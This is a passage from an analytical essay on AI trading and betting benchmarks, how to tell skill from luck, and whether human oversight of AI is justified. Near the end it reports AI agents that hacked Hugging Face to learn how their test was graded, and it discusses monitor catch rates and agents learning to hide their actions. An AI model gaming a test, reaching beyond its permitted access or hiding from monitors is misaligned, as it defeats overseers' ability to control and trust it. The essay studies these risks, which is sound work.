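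Frequent trading was a major problem. Under the rules that showed the rankings, Grok made 158 trades while Qwen, the previous winner, made 1,418. If each trade cost 0.05% of the account, 158 trades would use up about 8% of it and 1,418 trades about half. Qwen had made only 43 trades in the first season, so its apparent discipline did not carry over to another market.

Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told ThinkAdvisor that language models cannot really make money by themselves and need sophisticated software and data to have a chance. According to Azhang, the models are good at research but bad at deciding how much weight to give each signal. Azhang has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. According to Sina, Nof1 raised $15 million in May 2026, plans to enter its own model in the next season of Alpha Arena, and wants to offer the public a platform for building trading agents. That season had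 not begun by late November 2026, so Alpha Arena has not tested the much stronger models released since September.

### KellyBench: betting on a season of football

KellyBench, published in April 2026 by the company General Reasoning, gives models more to work with. They bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, replayed one matchday at a time. Before each of the 120 matchdays, a model sees the bookmakers' odds. Afterwards it receives the results and detailed player statistics, and it can write programs and train statistical models using this data. The odds include a margin of about 5.3% for the bookmaker, so a bettor without special insight loses about 5% of the money staked.

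Each AI model played the season five times, starting with a sum that Grady and colleagues scale to £100,000. They also recruited two people and gave each a week to build a betting model. One had worked on football models for two years, and the other was an AI researcher with no sports betting experience.

| Bettor | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football modeller | +5.1% | one run | one run |
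| AI researcher | −4.3% | one run | one run |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| Standard football model from the 1990s | −15.4% | one run | one run |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

The rules require at least one bet per matchday but allow bets of a penny. A bettor who staked a penny each matchday could therefore have finished with almost all of the £100,000, more than any model's average. One run of GPT-5.4 eventually did this after working out from its results that it could not beat the market.

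The human lead over GPT-5.4 is much less certain than the ranking suggests. The football modeller placed only 39 bets, and even if the modeller's own probabilities were correct, they would lose money in 38% of such seasons. GPT-5.4's best run earned far more than the modeller did, and its worst run lost a third of the money, so one season is not enough to show which is better.

The football modeller has a clearer advantage when methods are compared. People who had worked at leading betting funds helped write a 52-point checklist of good practice, such as allowing for changes in a team's strength. The modeller's approach earned 73.1% of the points, while the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, earned 26.5%. The checklist favours someone trained in the field. Still, when Opus received it in advance in three runs, its score rose to 55.0% and its average return to −0.7%. Opus could apparently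 carry out better methods than it chose by itself.

Newly promoted teams were the clearest test of adaptation. Luton Town, for example, had last played in the top division in 1992, before the match data began. In 22 of the 25 runs, the AI model found no general way of handling such teams. One run of GLM-5 recognised that its apparent edge on Luton's matches was an error and stopped betting on them, but kept betting on the other two promoted teams. Opus recognised several times that its statistical model was wrong about a promoted team, but followed it anyway.

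The instructions were partly to blame. To stop the models from using remembered results, Grady and colleagues told them to follow a rule-based strategy and threatened to ban them for betting on intuition, so a model that overrode its own formula could have broken the instructions. But the models were allowed to retrain their formulas on new results, and in at least seven runs they never did. Runs that kept adapting lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for those that never adapted. Several of the adaptive runs came from the two strongest models, which may account for part of the difference.

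Some losses came from errors of execution. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for sizing its bets but failed to use it, and in one run it accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single football match. Newer models may find such errors easier to avoid than bad forecasts. A different harness and a library of more than 30 research papers did not improve Opus's results.

### Why tests on past prices mislead

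All the models in KellyBench finished training after the season they were betting on. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled Manchester City's 3–0 win over Burnley but followed its statistical model instead. Leakage of more general information would be harder to detect. The season had 3.28 goals per match, compared with the usual 2.67, and 82 draws instead of about 97. A model that had learned only that the season was high-scoring, and no individual results, could profit by betting against draws.

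Grady and colleagues saw no sign of leakage. Leakage would have helped the models, so it cannot explain their losses, but it would cast doubt on any large profit. The football modeller may well have remembered the season too.

Tests on old share prices have the same weakness. A model asked to pick shares for 2023 may choose the chipmaker Nvidia because its training data describe the AI boom that followed. Removing the company names would not reliably solve this, since the model may recognise the period from the prices or the news.

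A poor choice of test days can also inflate results. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reports 28 runs in which AI agents predicted how a set of futures contracts would rank. Developers often check a trading model on days left out of its training. When these days were chosen at random, scores in 26 of the runs were more than 0.2 higher than on a private test. The gap was narrower when the test days came after the training days. With random days, a model may train on Monday and Wednesday and be tested on Tuesday, which is much easier than predicting next month.

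A lucky bet can look like skill even in a test that starts after the model's knowledge cutoff. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) describes a study by Steven Edwards in which a language model picked shares while playing 100 different investors. Their combined portfolio, weighted by company size, returned 29.5% a year. After adjustment for standard sources of risk, a statistically significant 9.65 percentage points a year remained.

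QuantPedia nevertheless attributes the outperformance to the period rather than to skill. The model favoured very large technology companies, whose shares investors were bidding up because of AI. The 100 investors also hardly differed. Any 25 of them produced 88% of the full portfolio, and a single neutral request produced 92%. The portfolio was in effect one bet on big technology companies and would have done badly in a technology slump.

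### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose a trader beats a suitable benchmark by an average of μ a year, and this lead varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ. If the years are independent, the average lead becomes two standard errors greater than zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after about

T = (2σ/μ)² years

| Average yearly lead (μ) | Yearly variation (σ) | Time needed |
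|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 300 months |
| 5% | 10% | 192 months |
| 10% | 10% | 48 months |
| 25% | 20% | 31 months |
| 25% | 10% | 8 months |

Even after that time, a trader with a real edge has only about an even chance of having passed the threshold. To pass it in a six-week contest, a trader would need a yearly lead almost six times as large as its yearly variation, which hardly any trader achieves. Alpha Arena's 17 days and HKU's six weeks were therefore much too short to show that one model trades better than another, though they were long enough to reveal bad habits such as excessive trading.

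Many small independent bets show sooner whether a bettor has an edge. In the merger example, a bettor with a true edge of 5 cents on each 55-cent contract needs about 384 bets to pass the same threshold. A person placing four bets a week would need almost two years, while a bot placing 100 would need four weeks. The bets must be independent, because 384 bets on the same election would be closer to a single bet.

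A lead of 5% with a variation of 10% takes 16 years to confirm. In a changing market, other traders may have copied the strategy by then, or the conditions behind it may have disappeared.

### Profits claimed by AI forecasting firms

Live contests mostly test general-purpose models with simple software. Some firms build much more elaborate systems and claim far better results. The founder of Preseen told Astral Codex Ten that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Another firm, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which combines bets on some shares with bets against others so that general market movements largely cancel out.

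The article's only evidence for the first claim is the founder's word; it includes no account statements or list of trades. If the figures are right, the money grew about 57,000-fold, or almost fivefold every month. At fair odds, any betting strategy would achieve this at most about once in 57,000 attempts. Luck would therefore be an unlikely explanation if Preseen had been picked in advance, but it was not, and successful firms have more reason than others to talk about their returns.

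FutureSearch's claim is harder to assess because the article doesn't give the length of time behind the result or how much the returns varied. If 25% is a yearly figure, ruling out luck could take from eight months to two and a half years, as the table shows. FutureSearch also reported beating Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins, which would make luck a less likely explanation if its records confirm it.

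The public evidence comes from tournaments, where no money changes hands between forecasters. Preseen's bot beat every human entrant in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest on financial questions. But its Preseen-Chestnut bot had dropped to 40th in the summer Metaculus Cup when the article appeared. Good tournament results make a trading profit more plausible but don't establish its size, because bots in a tournament don't trade against informed sellers.

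Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat the Kalshi result, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and competitors with similar systems were arriving. Astral Codex Ten suggests that much of this kind of profit comes from speed and diligence. A person may need hours to find a mispriced contract and work out its value, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can do this in hundreds of markets a week.

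Traders on a prediction market profit from other traders' losses, and it is unclear from the Kalshi claim whether the losers were casual bettors, professionals or other bots. If they were mostly casual bettors, the profit shows that an AI system can find many small mistakes quickly, but not that it adapts better than skilled people.

### Which people beat the market

Together, investors own the whole stock market, so their average return before costs equals the market's. An index fund earns that average cheaply. The other investors, as a group, also earn the average before costs, so they earn less than the index fund after paying for research and trading. Sina notes that most fund managers struggle to beat the index over time and sees no evidence that language models are naturally better traders than people. The contests provide no evidence that the models are worse than ordinary traders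 either, because one would expect the median human trader to lose money too.

The human edge in markets therefore belongs to a small number of professionals, and many of them owe it partly to machines. Grady and colleagues cite the mathematician Ed Thorp, who used the same methods to find an edge and size bets in blackjack and later in securities. Bill Benter made money on horse races in Hong Kong with a computer model that estimated each horse's chance of winning. He then combined the estimates with the public's odds, which contained information the model lacked, and bet only a fraction of the amount given by the Kelly criterion, in case the estimates were wrong.

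Their successors use AI in a similar way. Awesome Capital's *Wall Street keeps testing AI traders* (2026) reports that firms such as the bank JPMorgan Chase and the hedge fund Balyasny rely on AI for research but have mostly not let it make investment decisions. Their traders may still judge changing markets better than AI does, or the firms may want a person to be accountable for a large loss. Outsiders can't tell which, because the firms don't publish comparisons between their traders' decisions and what the AI would have done.

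## Whether the human edge can justify human oversight

Investment firms that use AI for research but leave the decisions to people are practising human oversight: people monitor an AI system and can correct or stop it. One common defence of oversight is that people cope better when the world changes. It needs four premises:

1. AI systems in use meet conditions unlike those in their training data.
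2. People handle such conditions better than the systems do.
3. People can tell when such conditions have arisen.
4. People can act in time.

If any of these is false, the defence fails. For example, a doctor who would have decided better than the software doesn't help the patient if nothing prompts the doctor to look. Most of the tests so far concern whether people handle change better. They hardly measure whether people notice a change and act on it, which are different skills.

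### Conditions unlike the training data

The premise that AI systems meet unfamiliar conditions has strong support. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Old records included those prescriptions, but a patient whose sepsis nobody has noticed would not have one yet.

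Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods and a small set of inputs. Such a formula can miss an unusual fact that should change the prediction, such as a broken leg, even if the newest language models would not. People may therefore keep their edge longest where older software is still in use.

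Newer systems have a related weakness: they make errors in unusual cases. Kapoor (2025) predicts that these errors will keep AI unsuitable until at least 2029 for settings that demand very high reliability. Kapoor wrote the paper, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, with people who expect much faster progress.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting

In the same 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They reasoned that much of the error in these forecasts comes from chance, as in the port example, and that people are already close to the highest accuracy possible.

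So far the prediction has held, because AI systems have no clear lead in the tournaments. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, counts the prediction among those that events have refuted or will soon refute. That is premature, because Narayanan and Kapoor ruled out only a meaningful AI lead, and a tie is consistent with that.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is weaker than the claim that people adapt better. If people and AI are both near the limit that chance sets on accuracy, neither has much of an edge. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is enough to keep people in control, since AI would then be no more capable than people who use AI. But a person who is as accurate as the machine may still be unable to find its mistakes, because when two equally good forecasters disagree, neither may be able to tell who is wrong.

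The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also rejects the most familiar form of oversight, in which a person approves every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that the person would end up approving decisions without really checking them, or that a system overseen this way would lose to a faster and less safe competitor. They prefer regular audits, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unusually, and automatic cut-offs. One model is the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far, which regulators tightened after the brief American stock market crash of 2010.

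Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed some of their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They remain cautiously optimistic that methods of control can keep pace, given enough investment.

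### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

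These rules do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a recent amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

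Article 14 covers an overseer's ability to notice problems and intervene, but it sets no standard for how often the interventions must be right. An overseer could therefore meet every requirement and still make the results worse.

### Choosing the right cases to override

A person who overrides an AI system, or replaces its output, can raise overall accuracy even if they are less accurate than the AI on average. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and the person in 80%, and the person overrides the AI in 20% of cases. If the AI would have been right in only 70% of those cases and the person is still right in 80%, accuracy on them rises by 10 points, which raises total accuracy by 2 points to 92%. If the person instead picks cases at random, accuracy on them falls from 90% to 80%, and total accuracy falls to 88%.

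In general,

change in accuracy = s × (h − a)

where s is the share of cases the person takes over, and h and a are the person's and the AI's accuracy on those cases. Average skill does not appear in the formula. A less accurate person can help by choosing well, and a more accurate one can do harm by choosing badly.

Choosing which cases to take over from the AI is harder when few have changed. Suppose the AI is right in 95% of ordinary cases but only 40% of those affected by some change, while the person is right in 80% of both. Taking over a changed case raises the chance of a correct answer by 40 percentage points, while taking over an ordinary one lowers it by 15. In the table, the person is assumed to spot 80% of the changed cases.

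| Share of cases that have changed | Gain from the changed cases spotted | Share of ordinary cases the person can needlessly take over before the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.4 points | 53% |
| 5% | 1.6 points | 11% |
| 1% | 0.3 points | 2% |

Overrides are most useful after a great upheaval, when even a careless overseer can do some good. But such an upheaval also raises the system's error rate, which a program such as the Drift Detection Method can detect. When changes are rare, the program is less likely to notice them, and the overseer has to be extremely selective about which decisions to override.

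### Experiments with people and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an overseer would.

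The results are given as Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If scores typically vary by 10 points from the average, a g of −0.5 means scoring 5 points lower.

| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
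| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people, but where the AI was more accurate than they were, giving people the final say produced worse results than using the AI alone. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. For every 100 reviews, people overruled the AI wrongly four more times than they corrected it. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%.

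Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, the premises about handling a change and noticing one are not independent. Where people are no longer more skilled than the AI, they probably also lose much of their ability to choose which of its outputs to override. Explanations of the AI's answers and statements of its confidence made no significant difference.

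These averages do not show what happens after conditions change, because the analysis did not group the experiments by whether conditions had changed since the AI was trained. An AI system that is better on average may still fail badly on the few cases that matter to an overseer.

People in the experiments also had little chance to learn when the AI fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 trials without practice, and only ten papers included conditions in which people found out the right answers.

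With such feedback, the combination scored slightly above the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly below (g = −0.17), though both results could be due to chance. The gap was wider when people also saw explanations of the AI's answers (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Berger and colleagues warn that none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

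Feedback would only partly help an overseer in a changing world. Someone who has learned a system's pattern of failures from hundreds of cases may find that pattern obsolete after the next change. In many jobs, feedback also arrives late or never. An employer, for example, doesn't find out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

Nearly all of these experiments predate today's language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, describes a later trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, some with the help of GPT-4. Doctors with access to the model scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors could use the model's answers but gained almost nothing from them, so the obstacle was how they used it. The researchers wrote the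 model's instructions carefully when it worked alone, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied real decisions by American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When they overrode it, nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm and one in ten did better. Most of those who did worse chose no better than at random.

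The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, which is the broken-leg advantage. The others tended to overreact to striking events. Gigerenzer's parent was right to react strongly to a single crocodile, but a judge who reacts that way to one notorious crime will misjudge many ordinary defendants.

A court could respond by keeping records of overrides and giving more discretion to judges whose overrides turn out well. Most oversight rules don't require anything like this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 oversight policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He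 would instead require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they use an algorithm.

### How well people judge AI systems

To know when to distrust a system, overseers need a realistic idea of what it can do. People with excellent forecasting records have recently been poor at judging this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

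Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be 80% reliable at software tasks that take a person three hours. It reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved a Millennium Problem in September 2026.

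Progress had sped up in 2024, a kind of change that people are supposed to handle well, and forecasters had to decide whether the faster trend would last. Todd, whose forecasts were better than most, often settled halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The misses are less damning than they might seem from their number, because faster progress makes every such forecast wrong in the same direction. They are closer to one large mistake than to many separate ones. Forecasters also got some things right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated AI performance on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment. The leading AI forecasting systems underestimated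 AI progress too, so the human misses are no reason to put those systems in charge instead.

### Time to act

Good human judgement is often slow. According to Alexander, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Even in the Metaculus tournaments, the professionals had three days per question. An overseer who has to approve a trade or a medical alert may have only a minute, so the best human results are weak evidence of what that overseer can do.

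The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 provides a disputed example. Palantir's AI targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had published no findings by late November. Anthropic's Claude reportedly ran in the system. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

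If outdated intelligence was the cause, human approval could not have helped unless the person approving the strike had newer information or time to look for it. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, although many people may have worked in parallel.

### Accountability and control over goals

Some reasons for oversight, such as accountability, do not depend on people being more accurate. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of a decision should be able to get an explanation and a remedy from somebody answerable for it, and a court cannot punish a program.

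Accountability doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A hospital can be liable for its sepsis software even if no nurse reviews every alert. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, which would put responsibility on those who can redesign the system. Naming an individual reviewer can shift blame away from them. If a clerk has a minute per case and little information, blaming the clerk for an error protects the company that sold the software and the agency that bought it. Green makes a similar objection. Accountability therefore justifies an overseer only if that person has enough time, information and authority to change the outcome.

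Authority over goals is a stronger reason for human oversight. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a defendant has a 12% chance of missing a court date. Whether to detain the defendant depends on how many people it is acceptable to jail to prevent one missed hearing. If courts detain everyone with that risk, they jail about eight people for each missed hearing they prevent. Even a more accurate model could not settle whether jailing eight people to prevent one missed hearing is acceptable. In a democracy, that decision belongs to voters and their representatives.

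This reason applies most directly to general rules, such as the level of risk at which courts detain people. It doesn't justify an official changing a well-founded risk estimate from 12% to 40% in a particular case. Still, individual cases can reveal that a goal was badly specified. A hospital might tell a scheduling system to minimise average waiting times, then discover that it keeps postponing the longest operations. Somebody has to see such results and have the power to change the instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that specifying what people want will become a larger part of many jobs.

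### Errors that differ from the machine's

People can also improve a system's results by making different mistakes. Suppose a person and an AI system each forecast probabilities with an average squared error of v, compared with the true probabilities, and neither tends to be too high or too low. The average of their two forecasts has an expected squared error of

v(1 + ρ)/2

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, averaging halves v. If the correlation is 0.8, it removes only a tenth.

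Even a person who forecasts clearly worse than an AI can improve on the AI's forecast when the two are combined. Suppose the AI's squared error is 0.04, the person's is 0.16, and their errors are unrelated. A simple average of the two forecasts has an error of 0.05, which is worse than the AI alone. But if the person's forecast gets only a fifth of the weight, the error falls to 0.032, which is better than the AI alone.

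Medical diagnosis provides evidence for this effect. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because people and models made systematically different errors. Adding a single AI model to a group of people improved accuracy, as did adding a person to a group of models.

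This supports combining both opinions with a formula that gives neither side the final say, rather than letting the person override the AI. The person also has to answer before seeing the AI's output, because otherwise they may repeat its errors. That requires human work on every case, which removes much of the benefit of automation. A second AI system from another developer might provide an opinion with different errors and less human work, although models often share mistakes, as the large bot teams on Metaculus did. The weights also have to come from past results, so a change in the world can make them wrong.

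### Systems with the wrong aims

All the accuracy comparisons assume that the AI system is trying to give the right answer. If it has learned to pursue something else, greater skill makes it more dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a test got access to the internet. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the test was being graded. They were capable enough to break in but lacked a reason to respect the limits of the task. A person who could not have carried out the attack could still have recognised that it was unacceptable.

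But a reviewer can only recognise an attack they see. If a reviewer has an independent 99% chance of catching each harmful action and agents attempt 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Repetition can also favour the overseer. If a plan takes ten steps and a monitor has an independent 20% chance of noticing each one, it has an 89% chance of catching the plan.

Both calculations assume that the agents don't adapt to the monitoring. Many AI safety researchers expect agents to become better at hiding their actions. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the agents in the recent incidents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, so people discovered the problem early. That is reassuring about current systems but guarantees nothing about more capable ones.

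The most dependable protections work even if nobody understands the agent's plans. An agent without internet access, for example, cannot attack a website. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of this kind would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. People still have to decide what access to allow, but they can do that in advance, without having to outthink the system while it runs.

### Overseers who use AI

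Overseers can use AI themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the proper comparison is between AI and people who use AI, and that in most areas AI has no meaningful lead over them. A doctor with a language model can check recent research in minutes, and a second program can search thousands of decisions for unusual patterns. These tools strengthen the premises about noticing a change and acting in time, where unaided people are weakest.

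It also weakens the original argument. If a program detects the change and suggests the correction, oversight no longer depends on the human ability to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a person working with an AI system can hardly do better than follow its moves. Where that is true of other tasks, an overseer who sometimes disagrees with a good AI adviser will make the result less accurate.

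If an overseer checks a system by asking another copy of the same model, both copies are likely to miss the same things. It is also risky to have a system pass decisions to a person when it is uncertain, which is one of the control methods in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. KataGo would rarely have done so against the ring attack, because it usually rated its position as won until it was too late. A separate program that looked for threatened rings could have alerted an overseer in time, but only after somebody had discovered the attack.

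Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that too much research aims to replace people and too little aims to make teams of people and AI work well. The experiments on overrides support the second point. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. On average these teams did better than either people or the AI alone (g = 0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to tell whether dividing the task helped.
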